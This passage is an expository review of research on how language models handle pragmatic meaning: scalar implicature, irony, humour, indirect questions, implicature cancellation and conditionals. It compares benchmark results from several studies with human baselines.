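GPT-4's answers raise the possibility that a model has learned a pattern of language but does not use it when asked about it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model has learned. For the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a direct measurement compares the probabilities the model assigns to "is" and "are" as the next word. A metalinguistic prompt is a question about language, such as which word is most likely to follow the quoted phrase. To answer it correctly, the model must recognize that "keys" is plural, but it must also interpret the question and report what it has learned.

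Hu and Levy compared the methods on three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The tasks included choosing the more plausible ending for "The archer released the" (arrow or interview) and choosing between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking the models questions. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Models also did better when the question included both sentences instead of one.

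The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Hu and Levy drew a similar distinction for language models, in which a model's probabilities are closer to its competence and its answers to questions are performance. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. However, Hu and Levy tested word prediction, plausibility and grammar, and their findings may not apply to implicature.

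### The 2026 scalar diversity study

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied both methods to scalar implicature. The study took Ronai and Xiang's 60 word pairs and had GPT-4o write 100 new sentences for each, making 6,000 items. It tested three sizes of Flan-T5 (Small, Base and Large) and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These are small, older models, so their scores don't indicate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

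For the direct measurement, Cho gave a model "The movie is good" and compared the probabilities of two continuations, "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". The model passed if the first was more probable.

The questions came in two forms, each with three wordings. In the one-sentence form, the model answered separately whether one could conclude "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good", and whether one could conclude "The movie is excellent". It passed if "Yes" was more probable for the "not excellent" conclusion. Comparing the two answers helps guard against a general tendency to answer "Yes", which raises both probabilities. In the two-sentence form, the model saw both conclusions, numbered 1 and 2, and had to choose one.

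In nearly every condition, the models drew the inference less often when it was measured directly than when they were questioned. The difference was greatest for Qwen2, which scored very low by direct measurement and close to 100% on several versions of the two-sentence question. The methods also gave different results for individual items. No correlation between them was higher than 0.27, and some were close to zero or negative.

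These scores, which Cho calls accuracy, measure only how often a model drew the inference. People rarely draw it for some of these pairs, so a model that behaved exactly like people would score well below 100%. To look for a more human pattern, Cho ordered the 60 pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and measured how steeply each model's score fell along the list. A slope of zero means the score did not fall. The table gives the slopes for the direct measurement and for the simplest wording of each question.

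| Model | Direct measurement | Question about one sentence | Choice between two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | −1.52 | −0.28 | −1.15 |
| Flan-T5 Base | −1.90 | −2.21 | −2.00 |
| Flan-T5 Large | −1.17 | −2.37 | −2.24 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | −0.28 | −2.06 | 0 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | −0.31 | −1.58 | 0 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | −0.29 | −2.25 | 0 |

The slopes appear to be in percentage points per pair. If so, a steady fall from 100% to 4%, the range that van Tiel and colleagues found in people, would give a slope of about −1.6. A model that always drew the inference for half the pairs and never for the rest would have a slope of −2.5. Several of the steepest slopes are closer to −2.5 than to −1.6. Cho also doesn't report how closely each pair's score matched the human rate, so a slope near −1.6 would still be weak evidence that a model draws the inference for the same words as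 people.

The new sentences add to this uncertainty. For one sample item, "The soup is warm", Ronai and Xiang cite the linguist McNally's argument that "warm" can describe a kind of soup, as opposed to cold soups, so "hot" is not a relevant alternative. In "The weather is warm", it is. Each pair has 100 sentences, and the human rate for the original sentence may be a poor standard for many of them.

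A small change in wording could also remove or create a pattern. On the two-sentence question, the largest Qwen2 model had a slope of −1.91 when the prompt began by describing it as a helpful writing assistant, and a slope of about zero with the other two wordings.

### When the two methods disagree

Qwen2 almost never infers "not excellent" from "good" according to the direct measurement, but nearly always does according to the two-sentence question. Hu and Levy's argument does not settle which result to believe, because it concerns models that do worse when questioned, and here the models did better.

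Qwen2's near-perfect scores are not good evidence that it understands implicature, because Cho's two-sentence prompts always list the pragmatic conclusion as number 1. The model passes if it gives "1" a higher probability than "2", so a model that always preferred "1" would score 100% with a slope of zero, which is very close to Qwen2's result. Hu and Levy avoided this problem by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results.

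The low scores are doubtful too. Direct measurement works well for grammar, because a model that has learned the rule should give "The keys to the cabinet are" a higher probability than the version with "is". But the probability of a continuation reflects what a writer would put next, which is often different from what a reader would conclude. Someone who has written "The movie is good" has already hinted that it is not excellent and has little reason to say so. The negative sentence also contains an extra word, which lowers its probability. Suppose that after "The movie is", a model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.01 and "not" a probability of 0.05, and that after "not" it gives "excellent" 0.02. "Not excellent" then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, which is a tenth of the probability of "excellent", whatever the model has learned about implicature. Likelihood scoring of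 yes-or-no items largely avoids both problems, because an interpretation naturally follows the words "which means" and the two endings differ by a single word.

A fairer test would measure how much "The movie is good" changes the odds. If "excellent" is ten times as probable as "not excellent" after a neutral opening, but only four times as probable after "The movie is good", the sentence has shifted the model toward the inference, even though the model still fails Cho's test. The listener who knew Mary's habits shifted in the same way when his estimate rose from 1/10 to 1/4.

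These problems also arise when researchers look inside a model. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) compared activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. In four open models, the activations for a sentence like "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" were usually closer to those for the "All pets" version than the "Not all pets" version. That may partly reflect wording, since "not all" adds a negation.

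Cho then shifted the activations toward "not all" by the same amount for all 121 word pairs. Pragmatic readings became much more common, but their frequency across pairs no longer matched the original pattern (correlations between −0.02 and 0.05). Shifting some pairs more than others preserved part of the pattern, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. Cho takes this as evidence that the models encode scalar diversity. But the experimenter chose how far to shift each group of pairs, so some of the variation may come from that choice. The uniform shift suggests that a developer who pushed a model toward pragmatic readings across the board could raise its score on a test like IMPPRES while making it less like people.

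When two methods disagree about a model, researchers should rule out causes like these before treating either score as a measure of its pragmatic ability. Swapping the order of the answers would show whether Qwen2 was choosing them by their meaning or by their number. Testing sentences with "only" would also help, because people nearly always infer "not excellent" from "The movie is only good" as a reply to "Is the movie excellent?" A model that understands the words should make the same inference, and should make it less often when "only" is removed.

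If the disagreement survives such checks, the right measure depends on the purpose. Anyone who wants to know how a chatbot will interpret its users should look at its answers, because users never see the probabilities. There is more reason to use the probabilities when studying what a model learned from its training text, if the developer still provides them. OpenAI, for example, removed the option to get the probability of any chosen word from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Outside researchers studying a closed model often have only its answers, and a wrong answer may be due only to a bad question.

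## Irony, humour and indirect requests

A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question shows little about how a model misread the text. A model that misses a joke may have interpreted it literally, or may have identified it as a joke but misinterpreted the point. Researchers can distinguish these mistakes with multiple-choice tests in which each wrong option corresponds to a different misreading. The format also suits irony, hints, white lies and metaphors, so a single test can compare how well models handle them.

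### A remark and four readings

Most items consist of a short story, a remark by one of the characters, and a question about what the character meant. Many come from PragMega, a collection that psychologists wrote to study people. In one of its irony items, two children are fighting in the back seat of a car, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The question has four possible answers.

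| What the father wanted to convey | Kind of reading |
|---|---|
| He does not want to listen to the children arguing | Intended |
| He enjoys listening to them fight | Literal |
| The air conditioning is keeping them cool | Association: it fits "pleasant" but ignores the fight |
| He has remembered his wife's birthday | Irrelevant |

Other items include a wrong inference as a possible answer. In one, Lenny asks his date where she lives, and she replies, "I live on the moon," because she doesn't want him to know her address. A model that answers that she is an alien has taken the reply literally, while one that answers that she is uneducated has drawn the wrong conclusion from the fact that her reply isn't a real answer.

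In humour items, the model has to pick the line that completes a joke. In one, Martha orders a whole chocolate pie and the attendant offers to cut it into four or eight pieces. The right ending is "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet." The wrong endings include a sensible reply about the number of guests and some slapstick with whipped cream. Getting the joke requires knowing that the number of slices doesn't change the amount of pie.

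### From short stories to sitcom dialogue

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven models on the PragMega items and compared their answers with those of 374 people. The items covered deceit, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor, humour and coherence (whether two sentences form a sensible story), with 20 to 40 items for each. A model's answer was the option number it gave the highest probability. The researchers also put the options in five different orders.

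The three smallest models did no better than chance. The best two, Flan-T5-XL and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to people on some tasks but did badly on humour, irony and conversational maxims. Text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55% of the time. When the larger models were wrong, they mostly chose the literal option. People made fewer errors, but their errors followed the same pattern.

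Hu and colleagues suggest that ordinary text makes some of these meanings easier to learn than others. In a story, one character may say "It's cold in here" and another may then close the window, which links the hint to the request. Writers rarely explain an ironic remark this way. In a further experiment, the researchers presented the remarks without their stories. In both people and models, accuracy fell most for irony and much less for indirect requests and metaphors. "I am getting cold" is a familiar way of asking for something, but "It is so pleasant here" could easily be sincere.

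In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the words in the stories, and the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. A model may therefore be able to detect irony just from "fighting" appearing near "pleasant", without working out who is doing what. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories, who would probably have struggled with them.

*PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test, with 28,000 questions in 14 tasks, mostly from existing datasets. It adds presupposition and words whose reference depends on context, such as "here" and "you". Its most informative results come from pairs of tasks that use the same material. In one task, a speaker uses a figure of speech and the model judges whether a second speaker agrees. In the other, the second speaker says yes and then adds a figure of speech, which may be sincere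 or sarcastic. Larger models averaged about 13 points lower on the sarcasm task, while people did about equally well on both.

Some of these errors were the opposite of reading too literally. When one speaker called a book a quick, entertaining read and the other agreed that it was "a fun little jog", the largest Llama 2 base model took the reply as sarcastic disagreement. The type of hint also affected models far more than people. Models' accuracy on figures of speech was about 20 points lower when a hint explained why the wrong reading was wrong instead of why the right one was right, while people's scores differed by only one point. Hints about the right reading shared more words with the correct answer, so the models may have been matching words.

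Some tasks in PUB have less clear answers. Sravanthi and colleagues had three people answer 100 questions from each task and measured how closely their answers matched the official ones, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.94 for sarcasm but only 0.35 for judging whether an assumption fits a conversation. A model that disagrees with the official answer on the second task may therefore not be wrong.

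Also in 2024, *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, by Yue, Song and colleagues, introduced SwordsmanImp, a test made from 200 dialogues in *My Own Swordsman*, a Chinese comedy about the staff of a Ming dynasty inn. The dialogues average nearly seven turns. In one, a young woman lets slip that she sneaked out of her house, then claims she meant that she skated out, as the Chinese verb can mean both. The intended reading is that she is covering up her mistake, and the literal one is that she skated from the capital.

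GPT-4 scored 94.0% in November 2023, about the same as the 93.1% average of ten students on a sample of 32 items. None of the other seven models scored above 78.5%. Yue and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the longer dialogues, noting that text-davinci-002 had scored over 60% on the PragMega items but only 24% here, which is about chance. But the two tests were also in different languages, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the drop came from the dialogues.

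Yue and colleagues also had five models explain remarks in their own words. CausalLM, an open model with 14 billion parameters, could often pick the right interpretation but not explain it well. It had scored 78.5% on the multiple-choice items, compared with 55.0% for GPT-3.5. But fifteen linguistics students found its explanations less reasonable, rating them 2.33 on average, against 3.17 for GPT-3.5 and 4.24 for GPT-4.

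The original short items have since become too easy for the best models. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) adapted PragMega's irony, metaphor and humour items into Slovene, and GPT-5 got 99% of them right. The English originals were public, so the model may have seen them in training. Either way, researchers can learn little more about such a model from these items.

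### PILAPS

Cao and colleagues combined short stories and dialogue in PILAPS, which has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Each language has 165 purpose-written items from PragMega, the 718 yes-or-no dialogues from George and Mamidi's collection, and 60 longer dialogue items. PILAPS covers eight phenomena, PragMega's seven plus the yes-or-no implicatures.

The longer items cover only humour, irony and maxims, where Hu and colleagues had found the largest gaps between models and people. Cao and colleagues took the dialogue from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. They shortened the background and changed the characters' names to make the scenes harder to recognize, but otherwise kept the original lines. They wrote all the answer options except the correct ending for each joke, which comes from the script.

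The researchers tested Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and three of Meta's Llama 3 models, and averaged each score over three wordings of the prompt. Only the Gemini and DeepSeek models date from 2026. The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning or set it to a minimum, so the scores don't show the best that current models can do.

Gemini did best, averaging 97.5% on the purpose-written items and 86.4% on the dialogue items in English, and 94.7% and 89.7% respectively in Chinese. These averages cover different tasks, so a fairer comparison uses only humour, irony and maxims, which appear in both formats. On those three, Gemini's average fell from 98.6% to 86.7% in English, and the average of all eight models fell from 65% to 50%. Every model did worse on the longer dialogue items than on the purpose-written ones in both languages.

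Cao and colleagues suggest that longer dialogue requires readers to combine information from several turns and pick up more social cues. That may be part of the reason, but the sample items they print are only three or four lines long. A sitcom joke can also depend on knowing the characters. In one item, a man has just broken up with his girlfriend, and his friend tells him to look on the bright side. The right answer to "What's the bright side?" is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con", which is funnier to viewers who know how much these friends love comic books. Cao and colleagues did not give the purpose-written items to people, so we can't tell whether people would find the dialogue items harder by a similar amount.

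### Comparing models with native speakers

Ten native speakers of each language answered the 60 longer dialogue items in that language. The table compares their average scores with those of the two best models and with the average of all eight.

| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 66.5% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
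| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7% | 85.0% | 65.0% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| All eight models | 41.7% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 42.3% | 52.3% | 49.0% |

Gemini beat the native speakers in five of the six cells and fell one point short of them in the other. DeepSeek beat them on Chinese humour and equalled them on English irony. The remaining six models scored below the native speakers in every cell.

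Each cell contains only 20 items, so one item is worth five points. Gemini's lead on Chinese irony is a single item, and its lead on English maxims is about one and a half. A reader who understands 85% of such remarks in general could easily score 8 points higher or lower on any particular 20. Testing more people would give a better estimate of how hard these items are but would not make the items more representative. All the participants were from the University of Cambridge, and Cao and colleagues treat the participants' scores only as a rough baseline.

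Gemini's largest leads are on humour, where the human scores are hardest to interpret. The test counts only the scriptwriters' punchline as correct, but a person who prefers another ending may still have understood the joke. A model may also have memorised the script, since transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are online and changing the names leaves the lines recognisable. Some participants may have seen the shows too, but they are unlikely to remember them as well as a model could.

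On these items, Gemini did at least roughly as well as the students. This is far from showing that it understands irony and jokes better than people do, especially since only one series represents each language. The evidence that the weaker models did worse than people is much stronger. Llama-3.3-70B chose the right Chinese punchline only 10% of the time, compared with 66.5% for native speakers and 20% for guessing. The difference between the model and native speakers is far too large to be explained by the choice of 20 items.

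### The pull of the literal reading

Cao and colleagues sorted the models' wrong answers into the kinds described above. On the English purpose-written items, literal readings made up an average of 79% of errors across the six tasks with labelled options. The share was 95% for indirect requests and 94% for irony. On those two tasks, only about a third of errors would be literal if the models picked wrong answers at random. The share was 48% for humour and 66% for the Chinese purpose-written items as a whole.

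These shares mainly reflect the weaker models' errors. Of the 805 errors on the English items, the two smallest Llama models made 315 and Gemini made six. All six of Gemini's errors were literal, but six is too few to establish a tendency.

Native speakers also misread remarks literally, but literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors in all six comparisons, by 6 to 61 percentage points. On English sitcom irony, 54% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 45% of the native speakers' errors. On Chinese irony, the shares were 76% and 15%, but the native speakers made only 20 errors, so their 15% represents three answers.

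Cao and colleagues think models may choose literal options because these resemble the remark more closely. For example, a father's remark that it is pleasant is similar to an option saying he enjoys the noise. The design of the irony and indirect-request items also limits what the results can show, because the literal option is always wrong. A model that had learned to avoid literal options would do well on these items, but it might also find hidden meanings in users' literal remarks.

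A test can check whether a model simply rejects every literal reading by including remarks that people mean literally. *MultiPragEval* (2024), which has 300 questions each in English, German, Korean and Chinese, includes such remarks in a fifth of its items. On Brglez and Vintar's Slovene version, GPT-5 got at least 97% of the literal remarks right, slightly more than people did, so it was not succeeding by rejecting every literal reading. Its overall score was about 82%, compared with 85% for people. It trailed people most on remarks that flout the maxim of Quantity, where it scored 66% to 69% and people scored more than 80%.

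### Thinking about the speaker

Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts that had the models write notes before answering. One asked for general step-by-step reasoning, and the other asked what the speaker was really thinking or intending. The models then received the item again with their notes and chose an answer.

Thinking about the speaker reduced the share of errors that were literal interpretations from 79% to 73% on the English purpose-written items, while general reasoning raised it to 80%. The shares moved in the same directions on the Chinese items and on the sitcom dialogue in both languages, although some of the changes were tiny. Thinking about the speaker brought some real improvement on the English purpose-written items, where literal errors fell from roughly 21 to 17 per hundred answers and other errors stayed at about six. The share alone wouldn't show this, because it can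 also fall when a model replaces literal errors with other mistakes.

Neither prompt helped every model. Across all eleven tasks, the prompt to think about the speaker raised Llama-3.3-70B's score by about 4 points in English and 6 in Chinese, but lowered Gemini's by more than a point in each language. The general reasoning prompt helped most on the yes-or-no items, but lowered the overall scores of the two smaller Qwen models.

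Part of the benefit may have come from a hint in the prompt. The most successful of the three speaker prompts asked what the person meant "beyond the literal meaning" of the words, a wording that strongly suggests the literal option is wrong. It averaged 68.5%, compared with 66.8% for each of the other two and about 65% for the ordinary prompts. Such a prompt might make the model misread users who are speaking literally, but PILAPS contains too few literal remarks to show this.

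### Differences between languages

Cao and colleagues grouped the models by whether their developers worked mainly in an English-speaking or a Chinese-speaking setting. The average score of models from English-speaking settings fell from 66.1% in English to 56.3% in Chinese, while that of models from Chinese-speaking settings rose from 67.4% to 70.7%.

| Developer's main language | Model | English | Chinese |
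|---|---|---|---|
| English | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 66.8% | 54.3% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 53.0% | 41.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 51.1% | 36.3% |
| Chinese | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 75.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 58.4% | 59.1% |

Gemini hardly changed, so almost all of the first group's fall comes from the Llama models, which lost about 13 points on average. Cao and colleagues found that the pattern held when they removed any single model, but at least two Llama models always remained. They suggest that training data is responsible, since only about 8% of Llama 3's training text was multilingual. That is a plausible explanation for Llama, but it gives no reason to expect the same weakness in every model from an English-speaking company.

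Translation can also create or hide differences between languages. One PragMega joke is about a mime who "went quietly", but the Slovene phrase for "quietly" doesn't have both meanings the joke needs. Brglez and Vintar replaced the mime with two clowns who lose their jobs and leave "without a circus", a Slovene idiom for not making a fuss. The new joke is of the same type but may be easier or harder than the original. They also found awkward phrasing in the English version of *MultiPragEval*, which its developers had translated from Korean. The awkward phrasing may help explain why GPT-4 scored 81% in Korean but 75% in English.

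*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contains 578 items that native speakers wrote from scratch in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, rather than translating them. Many of the items depend on local conventions. When a Punjabi speaker says that he will bathe in the Ganges once his daughter is married, he is expressing relief at fulfilling a parent's duty, but all five models predicted a trip to the river. When someone arrives late and an aunt says that the VIP is here and the program can start, the models took her remark as a warm welcome.

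Models also tend to err towards the literal reading in these languages. Where Singh and colleagues could clearly identify a literal option, the models chose it in 59.1% of their wrong answers, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, averaged 86% on the multiple-choice items, ahead of a much larger model trained specifically on Indian languages.

The models did much worse when they had to label a statement as following from a remark, contradicting it or neither. Gemma's average fell to 43%. Singh and colleagues conclude that models benefit from seeing the possible interpretations, but the labels could also explain the drop. The correct label was "contradiction" for 57.5% of these items, so a model that always gave that answer would have beaten Gemma. The models instead tended strongly to answer that the statement followed, which may reflect confusion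 about the labels as well as the remarks.

VakyArth works better as a collection of revealing examples than as a ranking of models or languages. Many combinations of language, phenomenon and task have only about ten items, and Singh and colleagues report no human accuracy. One native speaker wrote the items for each language, so we don't know how often other speakers would agree with the answers. The items use the Latin alphabet, as people often do when typing these languages, but average multiple-choice accuracy was about six points higher in the languages' own scripts.

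*You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses indirect and playful comments from four Chinese social media sites, rather than remarks written for a test or a television show. Eight language models wrote multiple-choice questions about the comments, which native speakers then checked. Under an advertisement for a religious visa that stressed the applicant's finances, one user commented, "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across." The joke changes a Buddhist saying about saving those who have an affinity with the Buddha.

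The same eight models answered the 4,735 questions. They averaged 68.7% on questions that other models had written, and the best scored 81.4%. People scored 90.8% on a sample of 300 questions. When the models saw only the comment, without the post and earlier replies, their average dropped to 29.6%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The questions therefore require understanding the surrounding conversation.

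The scores also depended heavily on which model had written the question. GPT-5.5 answered 97.3% of its own questions correctly but only 63.0% of those written by other models. Its score ranged from 95.9% on questions by Qwen 3.5 to 30.8% on those by Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen 3.5, which has only 9 billion parameters, had the highest overall score, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It may have scored higher because it is better at guessing which answer another model considered right, and researchers would need to rule this out before concluding that it understands Chinese jokes better.

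## The same words in a different context

The models that Hong and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when they saw only the comment, partly because annotators had removed questions that people could answer without the context. Other tests are easier to pass without the context. If a remark nearly always implies the same thing, as "I have to work" does in the party example, a model can learn that meaning and ignore the situation.

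One remedy is to keep the words the same and change the situation, as in the two versions of the party exchange. A model that ignores the situation gets one of the two right and scores 50%. If researchers give credit only when both answers are right, that model scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. If the same words appear in five situations that each require a different answer, a model that ignores the situation scores 20%. Researchers can also add a sentence that cancels the implicature and check whether the model changes its interpretation.

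### One question, several meanings

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, applied the first method to everyday questions. In one item, a timid house guest asks the host, who is sitting beside an open window in a draft, "Don't you feel cold?" The model has to choose what the guest is implying:

- You should put on a jacket.
- That was a cruel thing to do.
- Please close the window.
- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
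- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

The guest wants the window closed. But a parent could use the same question to tell a child to put on a jacket, and a friend could use it to rebuke someone for being heartless. A model that took the question literally would choose the last option and get this item wrong. So would a model that always chose the jacket, which would be right only when the situation called for that answer.

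To build the test, Arai and Ren picked 30 questions by hand and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. They then gave GPT-4o a question and an intention, such as to scold or to offer, and asked it to describe situations in which the question would serve that intention. GPT-4o could decline if no situation fitted, since nobody can make a promise by asking "Have you done your homework?", for example. Arai and Ren showed the resulting items to 62 people, kept the 819 on which at least four out of five agreed, and compared the models with that consensus.

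Arai and Ren tested twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 400 of the hardest items. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%, while GPT-5 scored 62%. People averaged 88%. This gap overstates the usual difference between models and people, because they chose the hard items partly for disagreement between the two. Requiring four out of five people to agree also practically guaranteed a human average of at least 80%. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

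Many of the models' errors came from reading too much into a question. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had refused to turn the music up sheepishly asks for it to be turned down. People understood this as a plain request, but a model interpreted it as an apology for ignoring the child's love of music.

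The second example also shows a weakness in the hard items. People agreed with GPT-4o's intended meaning on only 27% of these, and sometimes they preferred the plain reading. A model that always chose the plain reading, whatever the situation, could therefore score above zero, and perhaps well above it. Arai and Ren do not report what that strategy would score.

A model could also take the opposite shortcut and ignore the question. A timid guest and an open window already suggest "Please close the window", whatever the guest says. Some descriptions include the speaker's tone, such as "A dad sternly asks", which strongly suggests a scolding. Testing models on the situation and the five options without the question would show how often they can choose the right answer this way.

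Arai and Ren also tried a prompt that told models to consider the question on its own, then the situation, then the options. On the full set, it raised GPT-5-nano's score from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%, but it barely helped the larger models. Some of GPT-5-nano's gain may have come from clearer instructions, because its original 41% was lower than its 45% on the hard items alone.

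### Taking an implicature back

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested cancellation with a set of 271 items called ImplicatureX. It has 46 remarks containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations, 31 excerpts from the *Wall Street Journal*, 144 short exchanges adapted from earlier tests, and 50 other passages from telephone conversations. Linguists checked the implicatures and cancellations. Ninety people then rated how likely each implicature was from 1 to 7, and nobody saw an item both with and without its cancellation.

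In one item, a speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax". The model sees the interpretation "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" and has to answer "True" or "False". It then gets the same item with an extra sentence from the speaker, "I think they all do that now." Let p₁ be the probability it gives to "True" before that sentence and p₂ the probability afterwards. The researchers calculated three scores:

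- **Recognition:** the model passes if p₁ > 1/2.
- **Cancellation:** it passes if p₂ < p₁.
- **Belief update:** it passes if both conditions hold.

Suppose a model has learned only that "some" means "not all" and gives "True" a probability of 0.9 both times. Across all 46 "some" items, it would score 100% on recognition but 0% on both cancellation and belief update. The cancellation rule is lenient. A model whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.8 would pass, even though 0.8 still strongly favors the "not all" reading. A model whose probabilities moved at random would pass about half the time.

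The recognition score is weak evidence by itself because the right answer is always "True". Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested whether models relied on the remarks by showing them the interpretations alone. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted all 46 "some but not all" interpretations, presumably because such statements are usually plausible. GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode accepted 96% of them without the remarks and 83% with them. On the short exchanges, however, its score rose from 44% without the conversation to 81% with it, so it was using what the speakers said in those cases.

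The table gives the belief update scores, which require a model to pass both parts.

| | "Some" remarks | Newspaper excerpts | Short exchanges | Telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 80% | 81% | 76% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 91% | 84% | 76% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 74% | 79% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 65% | 59% | 54% |

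Models fell furthest behind people on the telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course," suggesting that they play golf near home, and then adds that the house is taking up their time. Google's small Gemma 3 4B had the highest score of any model on these items, but it also answered "True" to 92% of the interpretations without seeing the conversations, a tendency that made the first half of the test easy for it.

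The models did worse than people on these conversations mostly because they recognised fewer of the implicatures. People recognised 39 of the 50 and lowered their probability after the cancellation for 36 of those 39. Qwen3-32B recognised 21 and lowered its probability for 20 of them, so it responded to cancellations of the implicatures it recognised about as reliably as people did. GPT-5.4 recognised 22 and lowered its probability for 17 of them.

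Even the recognition gap is hard to measure, because people and models had to meet different standards. A model had to favour "True" over "False", while people passed if their average rating was above their own usual rating. Half of the test items contained cancellations, which lowered people's usual rating, so a lukewarm rating could count as recognition.

The cancellation scores are also biased against GPT-5.4. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues could read the open models' probabilities directly, so even a tiny drop counted. For the GPT models, they had to estimate each probability from ten sampled answers. If GPT-5.4 answered "False" all ten times before the cancellation, its estimate was already zero and could not fall. This probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.4's cancellation score on the telephone conversations (36%) and Qwen3-32B's (84%).

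A model also has to keep its interpretation when the new context gives no reason to change it. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models and found that those good at updating often did worse when no update was needed. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues checked for this by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a cancellation, and most models kept their original answer. But a model can easily pass this check without understanding anything. The smallest Qwen3 model favoured "False" on every original item, so it scored 0% on recognition, yet it scored 100% on this check.

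### A speaker whose hints fail

A listener can also learn from experience not to trust a speaker's implicatures. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* with a game in which models build structures from coloured blocks. If the instructions are to stack three blue blocks and then put "two blocks" beside them, a builder will naturally make the second stack blue. Such guesses are always right with one speaker, Pia, but wrong for eight of the twelve vague instructions given by another, Lisa. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions, and the builder sees the intended structure after every turn.

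On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-5.1's confidence rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa's vague instructions than for Pia's. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three models' ratings stayed high for complete instructions from both speakers, so the models were not treating everything Lisa said as unreliable.

In a second version, models could ask questions, losing 5 points for each. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. A builder that always made the natural guess would get 32 of the 40 structures right and finish with 240 points. Asking about every vague instruction would earn 280, and asking only Lisa would earn 340, assuming no building mistakes.

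GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and got 73.1% of the structures right. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every vague instruction and got 85.6%, while Claude asked about most of them and got 89.4%. Under the scoring rules, GPT-5.1 earns about 184 points, Gemini about 166 and Claude about 225, so Gemini lost more points by asking extra questions than it gained from getting more structures right. People did adjust to the speaker, asking questions on 37.1% of Lisa's turns and 27.5% of Pia's. Those figures cover only the half of participants who asked anything, and nobody answered their questions.

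### "If" and "only if"

Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" will not expect the money without mowing. Strictly speaking, the speaker could still pay for something else, such as cooking dinner, because in basic logic "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Listeners add "only if" because the speaker has named only one way to earn the money.

"If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" has the same form, but the speaker means that the pizza is there whether or not the listener is hungry. The speaker mentions hunger because that is when the listener might want the pizza. Linguists call this a biscuit conditional.

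*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed it. The question is whether Paul got the money, based on what Mary says, and the expected answer is "no". In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza, and the expected answer is "yes". Applying a single rule for "if" therefore cannot produce both expected answers.

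| How a reader treats "if" | Did Paul get €50? | Is there pizza? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-table logic | Can't tell | Can't tell | 0 of 2 |
| "If and only if" | No | No | 1 of 2 |
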